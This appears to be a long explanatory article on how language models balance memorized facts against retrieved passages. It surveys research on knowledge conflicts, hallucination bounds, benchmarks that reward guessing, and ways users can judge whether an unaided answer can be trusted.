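All these methods start with a model that has already memorized many facts and teach it when to rely on them. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) instead changed what the model memorizes. They later called their designs *limited-memory* models.

The researchers used a language model to find specific facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, collecting 54.6 million triples in a database. They also inserted a lookup into the text wherever such a fact appeared. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, a lookup for Napoleon and "birthplace" returns "Ajaccio". The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each token, leaves out the returned values:

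loss = −Σ m · log p(token)

Here m is 0 for tokens the database returned and 1 for all others. The model learns to write the lookup and use the result, but is not directly trained to predict "Ajaccio" as the value.

The method moved some knowledge out of the weights. On a test of completing factual statements, a model with 382 million parameters scored 58.1% with the database and 38.5% without it. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 52.0%. The 38.5% probably includes lucky guesses and facts the model learned anyway.

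KARLA, the system that Crespin and colleagues built around the YAGO database, applies the same idea to already trained models. It adds one special token for each of 99 relations. GPT-5 mini wrote about 37,000 training paragraphs containing lookups, and training again ignored the returned values. The researchers replaced the results of 10% of the lookups with a failure marker to teach the model to fall back on its memory.

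| Long-tail PopQA | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, unaided | 16–27% |
| Limited-memory models | 51–52% |
| Qwen3 with the subject's YAGO facts in the prompt | 54–59% |
| KARLA, without subject descriptions | 56–67% |
| KARLA | 79–81% |

The Qwen3 and KARLA ranges cover models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Crespin and colleagues suggest that the limited-memory models did worse partly because they learned language only from Wikipedia and because their automatically built database contained errors.

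Much of KARLA's lead comes from a step before the model starts writing, when a separate program matches the question's subject to an entry in YAGO and adds a short description of it to the prompt. Without the descriptions, KARLA beat the same models given YAGO facts in the prompt by only 2 to 11 points. The descriptions probably help the model choose the right lookup rather than reveal the answer, since KARLA scored only 18% to 27% when every lookup failed.

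These designs largely avoid having to determine whether the model knows a fact. The model looks up any fact of a kind the database covers, even when the subject is famous. This suits facts that change, because editing the database changes the answer without retraining. But KARLA needs further training before it can look up a new kind of relation, and it must rely on its memory when the database lacks an entry.

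Two other designs don't depend on a fixed list of relations. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a successor to the limited-memory models. It searches with its internal activations instead of a written query, and retrieves phrases instead of triples. It predicted ordinary web text poorly when its database covered only Wikipedia, but much better with an expanded database. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a model that keeps rare knowledge in separate banks of learned parameters. Small models with these banks matched ordinary models with twice as many parameters, but learned parameters are much harder to inspect or correct than database entries.

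### Search decisions in products

Google's developer tools once let developers adjust when Gemini searched, but now leave the decision to the model. In 2024, Google offered dynamic retrieval, a feature that decided whether a Gemini query needed a search. Developers could set the threshold for triggering a search, which was 0.3 by default on a scale from 0 to 1, according to The Decoder's *Google adds search to Gemini API with premium pricing*. Google Cloud's *Ground with Google Search* lists the later Gemini 2.0 Flash as not supporting dynamic retrieval. According to Google's 2026 documentation, Gemini determines whether a search can improve the answer, then writes and runs one or more queries.

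Anthropic also lets developers limit the number of searches Claude can make per request and choose which websites it may or may not use. The search limit reduces the cost of over-searching, but it can't make a model search when it wrongly relies on its memory.

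## What happens when memory and a passage disagree

The answer a model would give from memory may differ from the one in a retrieved passage. Researchers call this a *knowledge conflict*. Basic probability shows how to choose between the two answers, but models don't reliably choose that way.

### What a careful judge would do

Suppose the unaided answer is right with probability p, the passage's answer is right with probability r, and errors in one are independent of errors in the other. If the two answers differ and only one answer can be right, there are three possibilities:

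- Memory is right and the passage is wrong: p(1 − r)
- The passage is right and memory is wrong: r(1 − p)
- Both are wrong: (1 − p)(1 − r)

Given that the answers differ, the probability of each case is its product divided by the sum of all three. For a well-known fact with p = 0.95 and a passage with r = 0.85, the products are 0.1425, 0.0425 and 0.0075. They add up to 0.1925, so the chance that memory is right is 0.1425 / 0.1925 = 74%.

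| Passage right 85% of the time | Memory right | Passage right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known fact (p = 0.95) | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Fairly well-known fact (p = 0.85) | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| Rare fact (p = 0.2) | 4% | 82% | 14% |

A model should go with its memory when its memory is more likely to be right than the passage (p > r), and with the passage when the reverse is true. So a passage of the same reliability should change a model's answer about a rare fact but not about a well-known one.

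The independence assumption fails if the model learned the fact from the same page that the retriever returns. Suppose the page is right 85% of the time and the model remembers the page correctly 95% of the time. Memory is then right about 81% of the time, and the formula gives it a 39% chance of being right in a conflict. But the two answers differ only when the model has misremembered the page, so in those cases memory is almost never right and the page is still right 85% of the time.

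Memory and retrieval also tend to succeed on the same questions. In the 2022 study, the retriever succeeded about twice as often on questions GPT-3 could already answer as on those it couldn't. A judge should therefore estimate r for the kind of question at hand instead of using an overall average.

Memory and a passage can give different answers that are both right, as when a film has two producers. A passage that makes an implausible claim should get a lower r than other passages from the same source. Because p is the chance that memory is right today, it may be low even for a famous fact if that fact has changed.

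### Why early studies disagreed

The first large study of such conflicts found that models often ignored the passage. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name, date or number. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. The model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in World War I.

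The researchers trained versions of Google's T5 to answer questions from passages, then tested them. They looked only at questions a model had answered correctly with the original passage. After the passage was changed, a model trained on Natural Questions gave its old answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on a set of news questions did so up to 75% of the time. Many of the other responses matched neither the old answer nor the new one.

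Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023). They asked eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to answer questions from PopQA and write background supporting their answers. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. One passage described Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited the French government's website.

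When given two such passages and none supporting its own answer, ChatGPT kept that answer only 3.7% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.9% of the time. These figures exclude responses that expressed uncertainty.

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers changed the text. When Xie and colleagues only swapped names, the same models often kept their own answers. In one example, the altered text called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." Some of this resistance is sensible, because a passage deserves less trust when its details don't fit together.

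*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. The researchers replaced the people, places, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones, then asked nine models questions that required reasoning about the text. When the models got a question about an altered text wrong, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. In further tests, accuracy was lowest when the researchers had replaced around half of the details, which mixes familiar facts with invented ones.

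Training also matters. In the 2021 study, the model trained on Natural Questions had often learned the old answer during that training. Longpre and colleagues measured how often it kept this answer with

memorization ratio = old answers / (old answers + substituted answers)

The ratio was 29.5% on the model's training questions but 1.5% on new questions whose answers weren't in the training set. On training questions, it rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. It was also higher when the model had trained with a poorer retriever, presumably because it had learned that passages often lack the answer. Xie and colleagues gave their models no such training.

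### Passages on both sides

Xie and colleagues also gave models one passage supporting each answer. GPT-4 then gave the answer from its memory in just over 60% of cases, and in about 80% for the most popular subjects. The researchers call this confirmation bias, but it may be reasonable. Two equally reliable passages that contradict each other cancel out, so only memory is left to base the answer on, and memory deserves more weight on popular subjects. But the model had written the supporting passage from memory, so it added no new evidence. Someone who knew this would have weighed the model's memory against the opposing passage alone.

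Passage order can also change a model's answer, which is harder to justify. Llama2-7B gave the answer from its memory 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 82.8% when it came second. GPT-4's answers barely changed with the order.

Models also tended to give the answer that most of the passages supported. GPT-4 gave the answer from its memory 50.3% of the time when one of three passages supported it, and 91.0% of the time when two did. Following the majority makes sense only if the passages are independent.

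### Five newer models

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that studies like these disagree partly because they test different situations. If a model sees only a passage, its response depends mainly on how convincing the text is. If the model's own answer is also in the conversation, the response depends more on how well the model knows the fact. If the instructions specify which source to use, they influence the response most.

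To test this, Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, took 450 PopQA questions, 150 from each of three popularity levels. The least popular subjects had 27 to 373 monthly page views and the most popular had 2,893 to 492,490. A single false sentence served as the passage and named another answer of the same kind, such as a different director. The five models saw it under several conditions:

- **Passage alone:** the false sentence, then the question.
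- **After answering:** the model first answered the question unaided. The next message said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question.
- **Own knowledge:** the instructions said that the document might contain errors and that the model should rely on what it knew.

The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. The last column covers 100 of the questions and leaves out responses that gave neither answer.

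| | Right unaided | Passage alone | After answering: all | After answering: least popular | After answering: most popular | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
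| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

On their own, these models did not weigh the passage the way the calculation implies they should. With the passage alone, Claude gave the false answer for all of the least popular subjects and 98.7% of the most popular. A careful judge would have switched to memory above some level of popularity.

This behavior is partly defensible. A sentence followed by a question about it looks like a reading exercise, where the right response is to use the sentence. Every passage in the study was false, so we can't tell from it how often following passages would help in practice. If most passages are reliable, following them is a good policy for rare facts.

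After giving their own answers, all five models were less likely to accept false sentences about popular subjects, though the difference for Gemini was only 1.5 points and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. This is probably because models are more likely to know the answer when the subject is popular, but the main analysis didn't separate the effect of popularity from that of knowing the answer.

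DeepSeek gave neither the passage's answer nor its own in about a quarter of its responses in this condition, so a low rate of following the passage doesn't always mean that the model kept its own answer.

Jeripity Venkata also tried quoting the model's earlier answer back to it in a single message. This had much less effect, and GPT-5.5 still accepted the false sentence 98.2% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to whether the model had given the answer itself earlier in the conversation. But only the longer version told the model that a new source disagreed, which may explain part of the difference.

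Telling models to use their own knowledge had the largest effect on Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, which then mostly ignored the false sentence. This shows that they could have ignored it without the instruction. But the instruction only replaced a fixed policy of trusting the passage with one of trusting memory. Even for the least popular subjects, where Claude would usually do better to trust a reliable passage, it gave the false answer only 11.8% of the time. The study didn't test an instruction to weigh the two sources by how likely each was to be right.

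The results may not apply to ordinary searches. The questions are mostly about films, books and other creative works, and a real retrieved page is much longer than one sentence. A few of the false answers were also absurd, such as the claim that Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE, was the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

### Popularity or changeability?

A model may also be less likely to follow a passage about a fact that has changed over time, because its training text contained several answers. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *DYNAMICQA* with 2,500 *static* questions, about facts never edited in Wikidata, and 2,495 *temporal* questions, about facts edited more than once. Each question came with two versions of a Wikipedia passage, the original and one in which a similar name replaced the answer.

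| Answer matched the passage | Static facts | Temporal facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 84.8% | 66.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 68.1% | 50.4% |

All three models used the passage less often for temporal facts. For Llama-2, the number of edits also predicted the passage's effect on the output better than popularity did, with a correlation of −0.27, compared with a magnitude of about 0.10 for popularity. Marjanović and colleagues warn that retrieval may work worst for the facts that most need updating.

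The gaps of 18 to 20 percentage points in the table don't necessarily mean that the models relied on memory, however. They repeated their unaided answers despite a contradicting passage only 0.6 to 3.2 points more often for temporal facts. Usually, they gave a third answer instead. This may be because passages about changing facts mention several possible answers, such as all the clubs a footballer has played for, which makes them harder to read correctly.

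In the keynote *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) described changeability as the strongest and most consistent sign that a model won't adopt a passage's answer. Augenstein co-authored DynamicQA, so the keynote restates that paper's findings and isn't separate evidence.

Jeripity Venkata found the reverse. Across the five newer models, popularity strongly predicted whether a model would follow the false sentence, but the number of Wikidata edits did not. Jeripity Venkata suggested that the results differ because DynamicQA covers changing facts, such as who is prime minister, while PopQA covers mostly stable ones. That can't be the full explanation, because the static and temporal questions in DynamicQA come from PopQA.

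A more likely reason is that the two studies counted different kinds of edits. DynamicQA counts edits to a particular fact, such as who Rand Paul's father is. Jeripity Venkata counted edits to the subject's whole entry, and editors can update a senator's entry every week without changing his father's name. The studies also used different models, and only Jeripity Venkata's had models give their own answers before seeing the passage.

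Even edits to a particular fact don't always mean the world has changed. PopQA asks about things like a film's genre, which editors may correct or disagree about. The DynamicQA results may therefore partly reflect facts that are disputed or badly recorded.

### The effect of wording

Small changes in wording can matter more than popularity or changeability. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Most of their prompts gave a false capital, as in "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the real one.

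Larger models gave the answer from memory more often, partly because the smallest ones hadn't learned many of the facts. In 17 of the 31 models, memory had a clearly stronger influence for countries whose names are common in ordinary text. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such pattern, possibly because they were trained on so much text that they learned the facts well even for countries mentioned less often.

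The end of the prompt had a far greater effect. With the same false statement in the prompt, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital 0% of the time when the prompt ended with a plain question and 95% of the time when it ended with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

Post-training had no consistent effect on the use of memory. Compared with the base versions, it lowered it by an average of 12.7 points in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral-3. Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage made all 31 models more likely to give the false answer, which agrees with the 2023 results.

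Fouilhé and colleagues used raw text without the formatting that chat models normally receive, so the exact percentages may not apply to chatbots. But the results are still a good reason to doubt any estimate of how often a model follows a passage over its memory if that estimate comes from a single prompt.

Researchers have also looked inside models for the source of these choices. They have studied *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. As Jeripity Venkata notes, Jin and colleagues found in 2024 that some heads mainly promote remembered facts and others mainly promote text from the prompt. But Fouilhé and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Gaotang Li, Yuzhong Chen and Hanghang Tong that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. Adjusting a single head is therefore not a reliable way to control which source a model uses.

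### Comparing confidence with and without the passage

Whether a model follows a passage depends partly on how confident the model is in its own answer and how plausible the passage is. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each question came with a document containing the right answer, and with altered versions whose answers ranged from slightly wrong to absurd.

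Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg. The correct dose is 30 mg. It answered 30 mg when given the original document and 45 mg when given a version altered to say 45 mg. When other altered versions gave the dose as 3, 12 or 300 mg, it still answered 20 mg.

Models were also less likely to follow the passage when their unaided answer had a higher probability. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the topic. This change is in the right direction, but a careful judge would switch from the passage to memory much more sharply as p passed r.

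The next table covers questions on which exactly one source was right.

| | Only memory right: kept its answer | Only memory right: followed the document | Only document right: followed the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

Wu and colleagues then tried a rule that needs no training. The model answers once with the document and once without it, and the system keeps the answer whose tokens have the higher average probability. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 69.3%.

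The rule still favors the document too much, because almost any answer copied from a document gets a high probability. An improved version compares each answer's percentile among answers of the same kind. Suppose the model's answer from memory has a probability of 0.80, which is higher than 75% of its other answers from memory. Its answer from the document has a probability of 0.95, but that is higher than only 30% of its other answers from documents. The original rule picks the document's answer, and the improved one picks the answer from memory.

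| Accuracy | No rule | Compare probabilities | Compare percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 69.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.9% | 59.6% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3 | 50.0% | 55.6% | 64.9% |

These scores give equal weight to questions where only memory is right and questions where only the document is right. When only memory was right, the percentile rule cut the rate at which GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer from about 61% to 21%. When only the document was right, the rule raised the rate at which GPT-4o kept its own wrong answer from about 4% to 17%. The gain is about three times the loss, so the rule would stop helping if the document alone were right more than about three times as often as memory alone.

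For rare facts, cases where the passage is right and memory is wrong may be far more common than the reverse. If memory is right with probability p = 0.2 and the passage with probability r = 0.85, they are about 23 times as common. The model will probably be less confident about such facts, which would limit the damage, but a developer would still need to tune the rule on documents with a realistic error rate. The method also requires a second answer to every question and access to token probabilities.

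### Other ways to resolve conflicts

Developers can also train a model to follow passages more closely. Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted answers to their training data and trained the model to give those answers. The memorization ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. With unaltered passages, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on questions whose answers weren't in the training set, and from 21.4% to 25.8% on news questions. This works well if passages are reliable, but it also teaches the model to follow false ones.

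*Astute RAG*, a method from 2024, tries to use both sources. The model writes passages from its memory, groups them with the retrieved ones by whether they agree, and chooses the answer from the group that seems most reliable. Results from Xie and colleagues suggest two risks for any such method. The order of the passages can affect some models' answers, and a passage the model wrote can look like independent support for an answer that came only from its memory.

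Training can also teach a model when to draw on memory and when to draw on the prompt. *Knowledgeable-R1* (2025), which Jeripity Venkata cites, does this with reinforcement learning.

Augenstein describes a comparison of techniques, ranging from simple prompts to changes inside the model, in which none was clearly best. Larger models used passages better on average, but a smaller model could outperform them with the technique that suited it best.

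Augenstein's group also collected real evidence for fact-checking claims and found that it rarely conflicted with a model's memory. Models rejected real passages less often than results from artificial tests would suggest. A method that does well on a test full of false passages may therefore help much less in ordinary use, and could reduce accuracy if it makes the model doubt correct passages.

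## When an unaided answer can be trusted

Without a retrieved passage, a user has only the model's answer to judge by, and models often answer even when they don't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the lead author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three tries it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in the autumn. False but plausible statements like these are called *hallucinations*.

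### Facts that appear only once

A birthday is an *arbitrary fact*, meaning that no rule or pattern in other text reveals it. A model that has learned how numbers work can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read that comparison, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday this way.

Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that models which predict text well will make up a certain share of arbitrary facts. Their proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of the birthday statements in further text will be about people whose birthday the model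 has never seen.

A model that imitates this text well will produce birthdays it hasn't seen about 20% of the time. Nearly all of these will be wrong, because the model can't tell which are true and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are false.

The 2024 theorem covers models that write freely, without a question to answer. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions, and to training text that sometimes says "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

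err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of responses that are wrong, and N is the number of training examples. The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by N. |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model is.

Suppose the training text has 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 0.20, and the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, so a well-calibrated model will give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the bound falls to just under 8%.

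The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. If eight of ten statements give Einstein's birthday and the other two give the birthdays of two unknown people, the rate is 20%, although two of the three people appear only once. The theorem doesn't imply that a model will get those two birthdays wrong, since it may have memorized them. Those birthdays matter because they indicate how many other people the text has left out.

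The error rate is an average that weights each question by how often it comes up in the training text, so questions about famous people like Einstein count heavily. Someone who asks mostly about obscure people will see a far higher error rate.

The bound is also only a minimum. Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall many rare facts that its weights contained, and such failures add to the errors the theorem predicts. Smith and colleagues found that small models invent a great many academic references. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to do this, since most papers are mentioned in several places. Something else must therefore cause these errors, and they suggest limited capacity as one possibility. They say that this supports looking facts up in a database, even one built entirely from the training text.

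Kalai and colleagues derive their bound by comparing writing with judging. Imagine an even mix of true and false statements, which the model sorts by whether it gives each one a high or a low probability. Leaving out small corrections, they proved that

share of wrong responses ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

A model that misjudges whether a statement is correct 10% of the time will make errors in at least about 20% of what it writes. This includes errors that aren't caused by missing facts. For example, when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although there is only one. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly.

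### Why errors aren't inevitable

The bound applies only if δ is small. A forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 70% of the days when it forecasts a 70% chance of rain. The theorem requires a weaker property, which is that the responses the model treats as likely get about as much total probability as they have in real text. Ordinary training on text tends to produce this property. If the model gave those responses too little total probability, scaling them all up would improve its predictions, so training would make that change.

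This describes *base models*, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Later training can make calibration worse. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

A model that always says "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues also describe a more useful system, which answers what it can with a calculator and a database of answers and says "I don't know" to everything else. The bound does not rule out either system, because both imitate ordinary text poorly, which makes δ large. The theorem therefore limits models that imitate text, but developers can still train models to abstain.

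However, making a model less calibrated isn't enough by itself to prevent hallucination. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) looked for the simplest property that makes hallucination unavoidable. They define *innovation* as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training text. If the training text is entirely true, a model that never innovates never hallucinates. They also proved that, with high probability, a model that does innovate will hallucinate, even if it is badly calibrated.

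Under its basic assumptions, the 2024 bound weakens as the training text grows, which left open the possibility that enough text would end hallucination. The new bounds don't weaken as the text grows. More text can still help by leaving fewer facts unseen, but it can't eliminate errors in a model that keeps innovating.

These proofs assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for the birthdays of strangers but wrong for sums, or for a fact that follows from two others in the text. A model can therefore safely make many statements it has never seen, as long as it has some way of working them out.

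In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the theory on small models. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%. Calibration also got worse, which is why the error rate could stay so far below 100%.

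Miao and Kearns then trained four older language models on invented biographies and deliberately made some of them overconfident. For T5-Small, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training, and the rate of false statements fell by about 40%. The GPT-2 models improved by only 8% to 10%, and only when the repetition came at the start of training, while repetition at the end made them worse.

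Those figures come from models writing biographies freely. When the researchers asked T5-Small for particular facts, its accuracy stayed about the same after the repetition, while the model trained normally kept slowly improving. The repetition probably steers a model toward writing about people it knows well, which doesn't help someone who asks about a particular person.

### Tests that reward guessing

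Developers can train models to abstain, but models still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests used to evaluate them. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10% of them right, and scores 64. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesser's score falls to 60 + 4 − 36 = 28.

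In general, if a wrong answer costs k points and the model has a probability p of being right, answering beats abstaining when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | any above 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with some invented details. They propose stating the required confidence and the penalty in the instructions for each question. (For a required confidence of 75% they list a penalty of 2, but their own formula gives 3.)

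They argue that adding a few more hallucination tests won't help much if all the prominent tests still penalize abstention. Claude Opus's score on Li's factual test, for example, dropped because the model declined to answer more often. Search-R1's reward creates the same incentive to guess during training.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* is a test that does count wrong answers against a model. The firm Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, uses 3,000 unpublished questions and allows no tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know:

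guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

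The rate leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are wrong. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on 11% of the other 42%, which is 0.42 × 0.11 ≈ 4.6% of all questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Answers given that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 96% |
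| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% | about 79% |

The figures for Claude are estimates. The overall scores of the two Gemini models match the percentage of questions they got right minus the percentage they got wrong. If Claude's score of 48 was calculated the same way, its guessing rate implies that it got about 65% right. GPT-6.2 Astra was more accurate than Carbon, so it must have been wrong on less than a quarter of the questions.

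The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to believe an answer. Claude seems able to answer more questions correctly than either Gemini model, but an answer it gives is more likely to be wrong, because the Gemini models decline more of the questions they would get wrong. The guessing rate can be misleading in both directions. For example, a model that gets 95% of questions right and never declines has a guessing rate of 100%, yet only one in 20 of its answers is wrong.

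Some models now guess less often. The guessing rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis revised its questions in October, but GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed on the new set (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the rise is probably a real step backward.

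*AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 were both 39% accurate but had guessing rates of 64% and 81%. Grok 4 was wrong on about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%, a difference that an ordinary accuracy score would not show. The paper suggests that models that know less but rarely guess, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may work well with search tools because they are better at recognizing which questions to look up.

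Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall ranking, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and avoiding guesses 5%. For a model with accuracy a and guessing rate h, this makes an extra answer worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above

1 / (2(1 − a) + 1 − h)

That comes to about 58% with Carbon's scores and 84% with Claude's. This kind of ranking discourages wild guesses, although the test is only one of nine in the index.

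### Confidence on obscure subjects

Good calibration on average can hide poor calibration on rare facts. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer, and correctly answers 95% of questions about famous subjects and 65% of questions about obscure ones. If it gets equal numbers of each, its confidence matches its accuracy overall but is 15 points too high on the obscure questions.

Evidence is mixed and mostly indirect on whether models are uncertain about obscure subjects when they should be. In the TARG tests by Wang and colleagues, models were seldom confident in the wrong PopQA answers that a passage would have corrected, which suggests that they are often uncertain when they should be. But Badhe and colleagues cite studies in which heavy training to follow instructions made models' confidence less reliable on rare facts. Stated confidence can also be far too high in general,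 as it was for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

A model can also choose an answer because it sounds familiar. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 open models on multiple-choice questions and varied the popularity of the wrong options, measured by Wikipedia page views. On one question, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici.

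| Popularity of the option chosen | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | between 0.54 and 0.59 | 0.45 |
| High | between 0.54 and 0.59 | 0.03 |

Much of this drop probably comes from the design of the questions. In several versions, some or all of the wrong options were more popular than the right one, and only 4% to 10% of right answers were in the high-popularity group. A model that chose a very popular option was therefore nearly always wrong.

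A fairer comparison keeps the question the same and changes only the wrong options. Replacing random wrong options with the most popular ones barely changed Llama-3-8B's accuracy (44.9% and 45.5%), but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 62.8% to 55.4%. Famous names seem to have a real but moderate effect on those stronger models. Models were much worse at rejecting all the names offered. When "None of the above" was correct, the open models chose it only 11% of the time.

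Repeated sampling can miss rare facts because, as Badhe and colleagues point out, many systems discard the least likely words before choosing one, and the right word may be among those discarded. If a model gives "peasant" a probability of 90% and the system keeps only the most likely words that together reach 90%, every sample will be "peasant". The model will then look certain, even though it gave other words a combined probability of 10%.

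### What a user can check

A user usually can't see a model's probabilities or its training text, but can still check a few things before relying on an answer.

**The subject's prominence** is the most thoroughly tested sign that an unaided answer can be trusted, and Wikipedia page views are a public measure of it. The sign is rough, since models still get many facts about famous subjects wrong.

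**How often do people write about this particular fact?** The evidence here is stronger because it includes the retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues and the finer counts by Maekawa and colleagues. Most users can't count documents, but they can ask whether an ordinary article about the subject would include the fact. An article about a famous bridge is more likely to include its name than its opening year. Searching the web for the subject and the answer together is a closer substitute for counting, but a user who does that can check the answer in the results.

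If the answer could have changed, as with a football team's coach or a company's chief executive, the model's memory may be out of date even when the subject is famous. Naming a date in the question helps only if the model's training data covered the change.

**Does the answer stay the same when the question changes?** DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person, which showed that its answers were unreliable. Researchers have mostly tested agreement by repeating the same question. Calderon and colleagues also reworded and reversed their questions, but they did this to define recall and didn't measure how well agreement predicts a correct answer.

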